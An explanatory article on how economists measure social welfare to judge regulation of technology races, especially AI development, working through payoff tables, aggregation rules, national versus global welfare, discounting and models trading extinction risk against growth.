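# Measuring social welfare to judge the regulation of technology races

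## What a technology race is and what a welfare measure adds

A technology race is a contest in which developers gain from reaching a technology before their rivals. Drug companies race for patents, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) race for commercial leadership. A government can leave the developers alone, or it can fine them, tax them, pay for their safety work or forbid some kinds of development. Economists and game theorists use small mathematical models of races to study which of these policies leaves society better off. To compare the policies, they need a measure of social welfare, which combines the payoffs of everyone who counts into a single figure. The same fine on hasty development can raise welfare under one definition and lower it under another, even though every developer behaves identically in both calculations.

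### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are trying to develop the same technology. Each chooses a fast path or a careful one without knowing what the other has chosen. The first to develop it wins a prize worth 100, and the other gets nothing. A fast laboratory always beats a careful one, and two laboratories on the same path each win half the time. Each laboratory that takes the fast path also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

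A laboratory's payoff is its gain minus its own costs. Here that equals the chance of no disaster, times the laboratory's chance of winning, times 100. If both laboratories go fast, each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 80 |
| **A fast** | A 80, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 80 by going fast and 50 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 30 by going fast and nothing by being careful. So A goes fast either way, and B, whose position is the same, does too. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by departing alone. Each developer gets 30, but would get 50 if both were careful. Both being careful is the developers' joint optimum, because it gives the highest combined payoff: 100, against 80 when only one goes fast and 60 when both do. They miss it because neither has a reason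 to count the other's payoff. When B joins A in going fast, for example, B gains 30 but A loses 50. A gain or loss that a choice imposes on others, and that the chooser does not count, is an externality.

A regulatory regime is the set of rules, payments and penalties under which developers choose. Having no regulation is one regime, and a fine on the fast path is another. Going fast is worth 30 more to each laboratory than being careful, whatever its rival does, so any fine above 30 leads both to choose the careful path, and neither pays it. A regime does not need the force of law. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the accord as a regime with no penalties and no limit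 on speed. In Gan's model, the audits may lower risk, but each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up.

The two laboratories face a different problem when the danger is greater. Suppose one fast laboratory brings a 60 percent chance of disaster, and two bring 80 percent. Going fast against a careful rival now yields 40, less than the 50 from staying careful. Against a fast rival, going fast still yields 10, while staying careful yields nothing. There are now two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both are fast, and each laboratory's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar split in a model of two firms that decide when to stop developing. At low risk a firm continues whatever its rival does, but at high risk it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The paper opens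 with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. A laboratory in that position may need assurance about its rival more than it needs a penalty.

The table leaves out time, and models that include it need two rates. The discount rate is how fast a payoff loses value with delay. At 0.25 percent a month, the rate Gan assumes, a prize of 100 that arrives a year late is worth about 97. Hazard is the rate at which a disaster or a breakthrough occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of disaster within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12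 percent because a disaster can occur in a later month only if none occurred earlier.

### Three gaps between private and social gain

In the original table, A loses 50 when B joins it on the fast path. If B could match A's speed without adding any danger, each would expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40, so 40 would pass from A to B. The added danger then lowers each one's expected payoff by 10. The 40 is business stealing, the part of a developer's gain from speed that is simply taken from a rival. A's remaining loss of 10 comes from the danger that B adds and both share.

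Business stealing makes races too fast because a developer counts taking the prize from a rival as a gain, although this adds nothing to total welfare. In Gan's model, a laboratory can improve its odds by speeding up alone, but some laboratory wins the prize at any pace, so none would improve its odds if all sped up together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this pressure on companies, which risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race with a safe and an unsafe option. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after a round in which both players had chosen it. The result is in the direction the theory predicts,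 but a stylised game is weak evidence about how a company would behave.

Shared danger pushes the same way because racers ignore some or all of it, depending on the model. In Gan's model, three laboratories would all lose their stakes in a disaster, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a strict winner-takes-all race, the racers ignore the whole hazard. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following, and only a planner who adds up everyone's welfare has a reason to weigh it. Both calculations cover only harm to the racers, but outsiders can be harmed too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, where the victims suffer harm that the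 developer does not.

The remaining gap works in the opposite direction, because a winner seldom captures the whole benefit of what it has made. Buyers pay less than the technology is worth to them (the difference is called consumer surplus), and other firms learn from the invention without paying for it. A developer that ignores these benefits has too little reason to hurry, or to invest at all. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured both knowledge spillovers and business stealing among US firms, using changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of research spending. The spillovers were larger, and the gross return to society was at least twice the private return. Their data cover ordinary corporate research, so the estimate does not apply to a technology that might cause a catastrophe, but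 it is evidence against presuming that rivalry makes firms do too much research.

Counting users as well as developers changes the ranking in the example. Suppose the technology is a medicine, worth 300 to its users if it arrives early and 100 if it arrives late, because by then many who needed it have died. One fast laboratory is enough to bring it early, and a disaster destroys the users' gain along with the prize. With both laboratories careful, developers and users together get 100 + 100 = 200. With both fast, they get 60 + 0.6 × 300 = 240. The total is now higher when both are fast than when both are careful, so the fine that raised the developers' combined payoff from 60 to 100 lowers this wider total by 40. An economist would call that over-regulation, which means enforcing safe conduct where the welfare measure in use ranks faster, riskier development higher. The total is highest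 with one fast laboratory and one careful one, at 80 + 0.8 × 300 = 320. This is the social optimum, the choices that give the highest social welfare if one planner could make them all, and it differs from the developers' joint optimum. Gan draws the same distinction about his own benchmark, which maximises the laboratories' joint payoff and omits consumer surplus and losses to outsiders.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when the opposing forces cancel for a firm with no rival. If its technology is safe, the firm earns a profit and its customers gain a surplus. If the technology is unsafe, it harms society, and the firm pays only part of that harm, its liability. The firm's incentive over when to deploy matches society's exactly when the harm it does not pay for, divided by its liability, equals consumer surplus divided by profit. For example, if the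 firm would pay 20 out of every 100 of harm, the first ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the incentives match if customers gain four times what the firm earns. If customers gain less than that, the firm is too eager to deploy, and if they gain more, it is too hesitant.

Competition can lead firms to deploy a technology too early or too late. Choi and colleagues find that the advantage of moving first can push two firms to deploy earlier than would maximize their joint profit. But deployment also reveals whether a technology is safe. When the firms' technologies are similar and their own tests are imprecise, each may wait to learn from the other's deployment, so too few enter early. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly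 human breadth of ability. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The policies the paper examines, such as consolidating firms or regulating their resources, can improve welfare in some of these environments. Making the case for regulation therefore requires knowing which gap is largest, as well as knowing that there is a race.

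### Proxies and welfare measures

Some figures, such as the number of developers who behave safely or the probability of a disaster, are used as proxies for welfare because they are easier to calculate or observe. They leave out some of what a welfare measure includes, as the example shows.

| Outcome | Careful laboratories | Chance of disaster | Developers' combined payoff | Developers' and users' payoff |
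|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2 | 0% | 100 | 200 |
| One fast, one careful | 1 | 20% | 80 | 320 |
| Both fast | 0 | 40% | 60 | 240 |

Universal care ranks first and the race last by either proxy, and the ranking would not change if an early medicine were worth 3,000 to its users instead of 300. Neither proxy includes what people give up to improve it. A regulator who sought only to minimise the chance of disaster would ban the technology. The date of arrival is no better as a proxy, since a regulator who sought only the earliest date would ignore the danger.

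*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, calculates the probability of disaster when teams trade safety for a better chance of winning. The model gives success the same value whether it comes next year or in thirty years, so it cannot be used to weigh a lower risk against the loss from delay. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) measures welfare as the average payoff of the developers. It finds that enforcing safety raises welfare under some combinations of risk and speed, leaves it unchanged under others and lowers it under the rest. Counting safe developers would not distinguish these cases. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), identifies conditions in which punishing unsafe developers reduces innovation through over-regulation.

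A proxy can still identify the right outcome. Suppose a disaster also harms the public by an amount H, on top of what developers and users lose. One fast laboratory then gives 320 − 0.2H, and universal care still gives 200. Once H passes 600, universal care is best by the welfare measure as well as by the proxies. Someone who ranks regulations by the chance of disaster alone is in effect assuming that H is that large. That may well be true for some technologies, but they need to justify it.

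### Where the models come from

The earliest models concerned patents. Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) related market structure to the speed of research by having each firm make a single investment choice. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* pointed out that in such models a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of discovery, so no firm can pull ahead and the contest is hardly a race. Later models let firms observe and respond to each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues applied game theory to AI in a 2013 report, published in a journal in 2016. From 2019, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy strategies that have worked for others instead of calculating a best reply. In 2024 economists began modeling how fast a society should adopt a dangerous technology, and by 2026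 several of them, including Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh, had reintroduced rival firms.

### The order of work

To judge a regulation, an analyst first decides whose payoffs count and what value to put on time and on disaster. The analyst then calculates how developers would behave under the regulation and what welfare would result, subtracts what the regulator spends to get net social welfare, and compares that figure across regimes, including no regulation. Finally, the analyst tests whether the ranking holds when the uncertain numbers change. In the example, if users' payoffs count and the fine costs nothing to enforce, the fine yields higher net welfare than no regulation when the public's loss from a disaster exceeds 100. If enforcement costs 10, the threshold rises to 125.

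## Deciding whose payoffs count and how to combine them

Suppose a government is choosing among three regimes for a race between two developers, one stronger than the other. With no rule, the stronger developer gets a payoff of 12 and the weaker one gets 2, and the risks they take lower the public's payoff by 6. A safety mandate gives each developer 6 and leaves the public's payoff unchanged. An exclusive licence gives the stronger developer 15 and the weaker one 0, and lowers the public's payoff by 1.

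| Regime | Stronger developer | Weaker developer | Public | Developers' sum | Everyone's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 | 2 | −6 | 14 | 8 |
| Safety mandate | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Exclusive licence | 15 | 0 | −1 | 15 | 14 |

If only the developers count, the licence is best and the mandate worst. If the public counts too, the mandate ranks above having no rule, because it raises the public's payoff by 6 and lowers the developers' total by only 2. The licence still comes first, even though it leaves one developer with nothing. Everyone in the example is now counted, so anyone who objects to that result has to combine the payoffs in some way other than adding them.

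### Who has standing

A person or company has standing if the welfare measure includes their payoff. The narrowest choice is to count developers alone, as Han and colleagues do by averaging developers' payoffs and Gan does by adding up those of the laboratories. A model of a race must contain these payoffs anyway to predict what developers will do, so the measure needs no further data. It also shows whether developers would gain from a common rule and so might accept one. But it counts any rule that raises industry profit as an improvement, even at customers' expense. If a rule lets two developers raise their prices together, and customers pay 10 more for the same purchases, a developers-only measure records a gain of 10, while a measure that also includes customers records no gain because their loss offsets it.

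Developers can also have conflicting interests. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a company that supplies a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI system) to two firms that build competing products on it. Policies that promote price competition between these firms can raise their profits and lower the supplier's. Such policies help customers only when computing or data preparation is relatively expensive, whereas policies that promote competition on quality always help them. So the profits of one group of firms are a poor guide to what their supplier or customers gain.

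The usual reason for counting customers is that they receive much of a technology's benefit. Counting them tends to favour early release and low prices, but it can also favour safety rules if unsafe products harm their buyers. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) studies a game among users, developers and regulators in which a user gains b from adopting a safe system and ε × b from adopting an unsafe one, where ε can be any number up to 1. If b is 10 and ε is 0.6, a user gains 6 from the unsafe system and would lose that gain under a ban that left them with no system. If ε is instead −0.5, the user loses 5 by adopting the unsafe system, and the same ban would prevent that loss.

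A disaster can harm members of the public who neither build the technology nor buy it. The main argument for counting their payoffs is that they have no contract through which to demand care. Counting them tends to favour safety mandates, liability and taxes on risk. But an analyst need not add up every payoff that appears in a model. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models users, developers, regulators, and commentators, who can investigate either the developers or the regulators. Its regulators gain when users adopt AI, for instance through a tax on sales, and earn a reward when they catch an unsafe developer. Those payoffs help to explain how regulators behave, but a tax that gives the government 5 also takes 5 from a buyer or a seller. If a welfare measure included the reward without subtracting what someone paid for it, welfare would appear to rise with the number of offenders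 caught.

People who are not yet born have the most to lose from a permanent disaster, and they have no say in the choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. Many of them will die before a slow programme delivers any medical benefits, so he finds that fast development is often worth even a high probability of catastrophe. He notes earlier work in which counting future people could justify very long delays. But Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that even if future generations count for nothing, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce AI risk can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers.

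In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people existing today, and that most of the analysis considers their well-being but not their preferences. Including preferences may change the result, because many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. A measure that counted this preference would give the future some weight even if it left out future people's own payoffs.

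### Five ways to combine payoffs

After deciding who counts, the analyst needs a rule to turn several payoffs into one ranking. In the formulas below, uᵢ is participant i's payoff, oᵢ is that participant's baseline, and n is the number of participants. The last three columns show the results of each rule for the two developers in the example, with a baseline of zero.

| Rule | Formula | No rule | Mandate | Licence |
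|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + … + uₙ | 14 | 12 | 15 |
| Average | (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n | 7 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Nash product | (u₁ − o₁) × … × (uₙ − oₙ) | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Maximin | the smallest of u₁, …, uₙ | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Pareto comparison | better for someone, worse for nobody | unranked | unranked | unranked |

The sum and the average are both utilitarian rules, and they give the same ranking whenever the number of participants is fixed. Their rankings can differ if a regulation changes that number. Suppose two developers would get 7 each, and admitting a third would leave all three with 5. The sum rises from 14 to 15 while the average falls from 7 to 5, so admitting the third developer is better by the sum but worse by the average. Neither rule depends on how the total is divided. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024), which maximises the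 total, acknowledges that a fairer distribution of the same total might be more desirable. Preferring the fairer distribution would settle ties, but an analyst would still have to decide how much of the total to give up for fairness.

The Nash product does make that trade. In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) measure each person's gain from an origin, one of the worst states for everyone. They derive the function from criteria that they argue a reasonable welfare measure should satisfy. Multiplying the gains favours equal shares: two developers with 6 each score 36, while 12 and 2 score 24. A developer who gains nothing makes the product zero, which is why the licence does so badly.

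In a dangerous race, though, the worst state may be far worse than earning nothing. If each developer could lose 10, the gains under no rule become 22 and 12, and the products of the two gains are 264 for no rule, 256 for the mandate and 250 for the licence. If each could lose 30, the products are 1,350 for the licence, 1,344 for no rule and 1,296 for the mandate, which is the same order as the sum gives. Lowering the baseline to allow for worse disasters therefore gives equality less weight in the product, even though the three regimes have not changed.

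Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, criticises the product because a change that someone very close to the baseline would hardly notice can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose one person is 0.01 above the baseline and another is 1,000 above it. Raising the first to 0.03 and cutting the second to 400 increases the product from 10 to 12, although the first gains only 0.02 and the second loses 600.

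Maximin goes further and ranks regimes by the payoff of whoever is worst off. In the example, the mandate comes first at 6, then no rule at 2, then the licence at 0. Maximin gives no weight to anyone else, so it would still rank the mandate above a regime that gave the developers 100 and 5.9. A less extreme rule gives extra weight to the worse off without ignoring the rest. One version adds up the square roots of the payoffs, so each extra unit counts for less the more a developer already has. The mandate then scores 4.90, no rule 4.88 and the licence 3.87. The mandate narrowly beats no rule because its greater equality slightly more than offsets its lower total.

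Under a Pareto comparison, one regime is better than another if it makes at least one participant better off and nobody worse off. The three regimes cannot be ranked this way. Moving from no rule to the mandate lowers the stronger developer's payoff by 6, and moving from either of them to the licence lowers the weaker developer's payoff. Most real regulations make someone worse off, so the comparison rarely settles disputes about them. Payments can sometimes produce agreement where the regimes alone do not. If the stronger developer took the licence, then paid its rival 6.5 and the public 1.5, the three would end up with 7, 6.5 and 0.5, and each would be better off than under the mandate. This works only if the regime includes the payments, because a licence that could fund compensation but does not still leaves the weaker developer with nothing.

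### Comparing one party's gain with another's

Adding 12 and 2 assumes that a unit of payoff is worth the same to both developers. If each unit is worth twice as much to the weaker one, the sums become 16 for no rule, 18 for the mandate and 15 for the licence, which reverses the original order. The reversal happens at a weight of 1.5, where all three regimes score 15. The Nash product avoids this problem because doubling one developer's units, including the baseline, doubles the product under every regime and so preserves the ranking. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng points out that a Pareto comparison also needs no common unit between people, but that questions about distribution do. He defends comparing utility between people, although many economists reject it.

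The best-known defence of summing utilities is Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Critics had rejected the older idea that welfare is a sum of feelings that anyone can measure by intuition. The economist Abram Bergson had proposed replacing it with a function of any form, chosen according to one's own ethical judgments. Harsanyi argued that rational choice under risk leaves much less freedom in choosing the function. Suppose that each person's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and treating people alike makes the weights equal once their utilities are in the same units.

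Suppose a winner-takes-all race gives one of two people a utility of 12 and the other nothing, with a coin toss deciding who wins, while the alternative guarantees each of them 6. Each person expects 6 either way and is indifferent, so on Harsanyi's assumptions society must be indifferent too. Maximin violates this because the worst-off person gets 6 under the guarantee and 0 whichever way the coin lands. Harsanyi also argued, more intuitively, that someone with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position would maximise expected utility, which here means the average. This works only if the figures are utilities. If they were sums of money, a cautious person might well prefer a certain 6 to an even chance of 15 or nothing, and so prefer the mandate to the licence.

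Those who give priority to the worst off reply that a later gain can make up for a person's own earlier loss, but not in the same way for someone else's. Before the coin is tossed, both people have the same prospects, but it is certain that one of them will end up with nothing. If what matters is how people end up, society has a reason to prefer the guarantee even though neither person does. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls objected instead that utilities derived from choices under risk only express people's attitudes toward gambling, which have no moral significance. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) reports and disputes this objection. If Arrow and Rawls are right, Harsanyi's theorem applies to sums of those utilities but does not prove that welfare is a sum of well-being.

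Both sides also depend on comparisons between people. Harsanyi explains that the sum requires comparing differences, such as whether one person gains more than another loses, while maximin requires comparing levels, to find out who is worst off. He concedes that our knowledge of other minds is poor, but argues that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. When we decide which friend should have a spare concert ticket, we ask who would enjoy it most, and we often have some idea. He treats the satisfaction someone gets from a position as a function of their resources and psychology, with the same function for everyone. We know it only roughly, so we should expect errors, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from our own.

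The payoffs under the three regimes are changes in welfare, not levels, so they don't show who is worst off. If the public joins the developers as a third participant, the smallest payoffs are −6 under no rule, 0 under the mandate and −1 under the licence, which seems to make the licence better than no rule by maximin. But the −6 does not show how well off the public ends up, and it may be a loss spread over millions of people, some poor and some rich. A developer's payoff of zero does not measure hardship either, since the owners of a company that earns nothing from a race may still be wealthy. Applying maximin to the developers' payoffs protects the weaker company, which is a reasonable aim for competition policy but is not the same as protecting the worst-off people.

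Giving priority to people who are badly off can favour faster development. Bostrom finds that it shortens his recommended timelines further, plausibly because the gravely ill have the least time to wait for a cure. The same principle would favour more caution if the poorest people were the most exposed to a disaster or the last to receive the technology's benefits.

### National and global welfare

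Now suppose that the stronger developer is in country A and the weaker one is in country B, and that each country bears half of the public's loss. Each country's regulator counts only its own developer's payoff and its country's half of that loss.

| Regime | Country A | Country B | Both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Safety mandate | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Exclusive licence | 14.5 | −0.5 | 14 |

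Regulator A would refuse a safety mandate because its own measure would fall from 9 to 6. That measure leaves out the 4 that B's developer would gain and the 3 that B's public would save. B could therefore pay A any amount between 3 and 7 to accept the mandate, and both would be better off than with no rule. A's refusal does not show that the mandate is bad for the world.

Adler, Andreana and de Jong (2026), in *Competing firms, competing regulators*, calculate a similar conflict for aviation emissions. Their basic model has two regions with one airline each, and it defines welfare as follows:

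- Region: ½ × consumer surplus + profit of its own airline + its own revenue from emissions charges − ½ × environmental damage.
- World: all consumer surplus + both airlines' profits + all revenue from charges − all environmental damage.

In the paper's more detailed case study of Europe and North America, coordinated charges that differ by region produce the highest combined welfare, about €14 billion a year more than no charges. Europe gains €18.8 billion, while North America loses €4.8 billion and would do better if each region set its own charge. The paper estimates that Europe would have to pay North America roughly €7 billion to €10 billion a year to sustain cooperation. Airlines are not in a technology race, so these amounts don't apply to AI, but the accounting would be the same.

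A rule can also raise welfare in the country that adopts it while lowering global welfare. Suppose each of two countries can exempt its own developer from safety tests. An exemption raises the welfare of the country that grants it by 5 and lowers the other country's by 7, through lost business and added danger. Each country gains 5 by granting an exemption, whatever the other does, but each exemption lowers the global total by 2. If both grant one, each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. National regulators can thus repeat the race between developers, because each government ignores the harm its choice does abroad.

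Strict rules can have the same effect. In Adler and colleagues' basic model, each region's regulator ignores the losses that its charge imposes on the other region's passengers and airline, so together they set charges too high. If the environmental damage is small enough, the result is worse for the world than no regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) expects governments in an AI race to make the opposite mistake. It argues that the United States and China both profess support for responsible AI but delay or dilute actual constraints because they see AI as an arms race. This argument is legal and political and does not rest on a welfare calculation. Whether governments regulate too much or too little depends on whether other countries are harmed by the regulation or by its absence.

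Two governments can agree on a policy that benefits them both and still lower global welfare if it harms third countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant work. An uncontrolled system would be ruinous for both. They show that pausing can be in a state's own interest once it thinks a loss of control would be harmful enough. The model has no third countries, so the threshold at which a state prefers to pause may differ from the one at which a pause would be better for the world.

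A simpler calculation illustrates the gap. Roussel and colleagues assign racing a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a state that races loses C if there is a catastrophe and wins a prize worth 1 if there isn't. Compared with nobody building the technology, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C to that state, so it should stop if C is above about 5.7. Suppose also that other countries would together lose four times as much in a catastrophe and gain nothing if the race ended safely. Counting their losses as well, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.75C, and the state should stop if C is above about 1.1. For any value of C between the two, racing raises the state's own welfare and lowers the world's.

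## Putting speed, delay and disaster on one scale

In the last example, a state weighed a prize against a catastrophe, but the timing of either made no difference. A safety rule usually makes a technology arrive later as well as more safely, so an analyst has to decide how much extra risk is worth taking to save a year. This formula puts both on one scale:

welfare = (1 − P) × e^(−rT) × V − P × D

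V is the value of the technology on the day it arrives safely, T is the number of years until then, and r is the annual discount rate. P is the chance that the technology brings disaster instead, and D is the damage a disaster does in addition to the loss of V.

Suppose a strict regime would bring the technology in 10 years with a 2 percent chance of disaster, and a lax one would bring it in 5 years with a 10 percent chance. With D at zero, welfare is as follows.

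| Discount rate | Slow regime | Fast regime |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 0.726V | 0.775V |
| 1% a year | 0.887V | 0.856V |

With the same estimate of the danger, the fast regime yields higher welfare at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and the slow one does at 1 percent. The two are equal at about 1.7 percent. Gan's rate of 0.25 percent a month comes to 3 percent a year, so an analyst who used it would favour the fast regime.

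A large enough D reverses that result. At a 3 percent discount rate, the fast regime leads by about 0.049V, but its risk is 8 percentage points higher. It therefore loses if 0.08 × D exceeds 0.049V, or D is above about 0.61V. This calculation uses the same D whether the disaster comes in 5 years or in 10. If the analyst also discounts D from the date the disaster occurs, the threshold rises to about 0.68V.

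*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a welfare model to judge when to release open-weight AI (systems that anyone can download and run). It discounts the harm after release in this way and also subtracts a fixed amount for each year of delay. In the example at 1 percent, the slow regime scores 0.031V higher but takes five years longer, so a deduction of just over 0.006V a year would make the fast regime score higher again. An analyst who uses both the deduction and a discount rate should check that they represent different losses, so that delay isn't counted twice.

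### Four ways to count a disaster

The ranking also depends on what a disaster is assumed to destroy. Suppose V is 100, of which 10 is the developer's prize, and r is 3 percent. The last column of the table below shows the value of cutting the fast regime's risk from 10 to 9 percent.

| What a disaster costs | Slow regime | Fast regime | One point less risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's prize | 7.26 | 7.75 | 0.09 |
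| All future benefits | 72.6 | 77.5 | 0.86 |
| All future benefits, plus D = 100 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 1.86 |
| More than any benefit could offset | 2% risk | 10% risk | above any price |

If a disaster's harm is measured only by the developer's lost payoff, no disaster can be worse than losing the prize. A safety test that costs 0.5 and removes one point of risk then looks like a waste of money, although it would save everyone 0.86 in total. By this measure, a developer who expects to lose the race has almost nothing at stake and should accept nearly any risk for a chance of winning.

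Multiplying all future payoffs by a survival probability counts everyone's loss, but it makes the size of the benefit irrelevant to the trade-off. At a 3 percent discount rate, a five-year delay reduces V by 14 percent, so avoiding the delay justifies a risk of disaster of up to 14 percent. At a 1 percent rate, the limit is 5 percent. Making the technology a thousand times more valuable would not change either limit, because a disaster would then destroy a thousand times as much.

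This works only if V includes everything that a disaster would destroy. If V is only the gain from having the technology, it leaves out the world that already exists, and the loss of that world belongs in D. Adding that loss to D would count it twice if V is the value of the whole future, which already includes the existing world.

A separate damage term allows the harm from a disaster to far exceed the technology's value. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses such a term to compare when developers deploy with when they should. Let I be the cost of deploying, π the chance that the technology is safe, and D the damage each developer suffers in a disaster. In a winner-takes-all race between two developers, each deploys once the technology's value reaches I/π. The social threshold is (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, which counts the damage to both. If I is 10 and π is 0.9, developers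 deploy at a value of about 11, but society should wait for a value of about 33 if D is 100, and about 122 if D is 500. Because the developers' threshold doesn't change with D, the welfare loss from the race depends heavily on D, which nobody has observed.

Giving absolute priority to avoiding disaster effectively makes D infinite, so there is no need to choose a value for it. The slow regime then ranks first at any discount rate. But a regime that took a thousand years to reduce the risk from 2 percent to 1.9 percent would rank above the slow one. A regulator could soften the rule by forbidding any risk above 3 percent and choosing the fastest regime that remains. That allows ordinary trade-offs below the limit, but it treats risks of 2.9 and 3.1 percent as completely different even though estimates of P are nowhere near that precise.

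### Trading extinction risk for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, does not take V as given but builds it up from what people consume. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction. A person who consumes c a year gets the utility

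u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The curvature γ determines how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Society should keep taking the gamble until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, because the ratio of growth to risk here is 10. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at around $250,000, which is about 6 years of consumption at around $40,000 per person. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another increase in consumption, so at some point the gamble stops being worthwhile.

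When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility, so the stopping point is far off. Society runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7. Society then stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6, and society should not run the AI for either value of γ.

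In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If it doesn't adopt AI, it grows at an ordinary 2 percent a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Curvature γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

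When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies so little risk because it would raise utility only from 6 to its maximum of 7. By a rough calculation, that gain is worth a risk of at most one in seven (14 percent). Ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway, which halves the figure in Jones's calculation. He finds the result for γ near 1 unappealing, and much of the economics literature uses higher values. But any choice of γ here extends evidence about ordinary income differences to levels of wealth that nobody has experienced.

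The last column is so much higher because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and this gain is in the same units as the risk of extinction. Halving the death rate also reverses the effect of putting more weight on the future. When γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves them, because every later generation would also live longer.

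Jones gives a simpler case in which a constant number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population, so someone who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it. The result depends on adding utility, because the average utility of the people alive at each moment would not rise with longer lifespans.

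Neither model lets society wait for the technology to become safer, although Jones notes that waiting may be best. Houlden (2024), in a commentary also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends the model to include pauses. His code originally searched for the best pause only among nearby options. He corrected this error in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pauses are worthwhile.

### Paying to reduce the risk

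Economists usually price a risk of death with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. United States agencies use roughly this figure to judge safety rules.

In his 2025 paper, Jones multiplies a $10 million value of a statistical life by a 1 percent risk of death from AI and gets $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Because the money would protect all of a person's remaining years, he spreads it over time. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income annually could be appropriate. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

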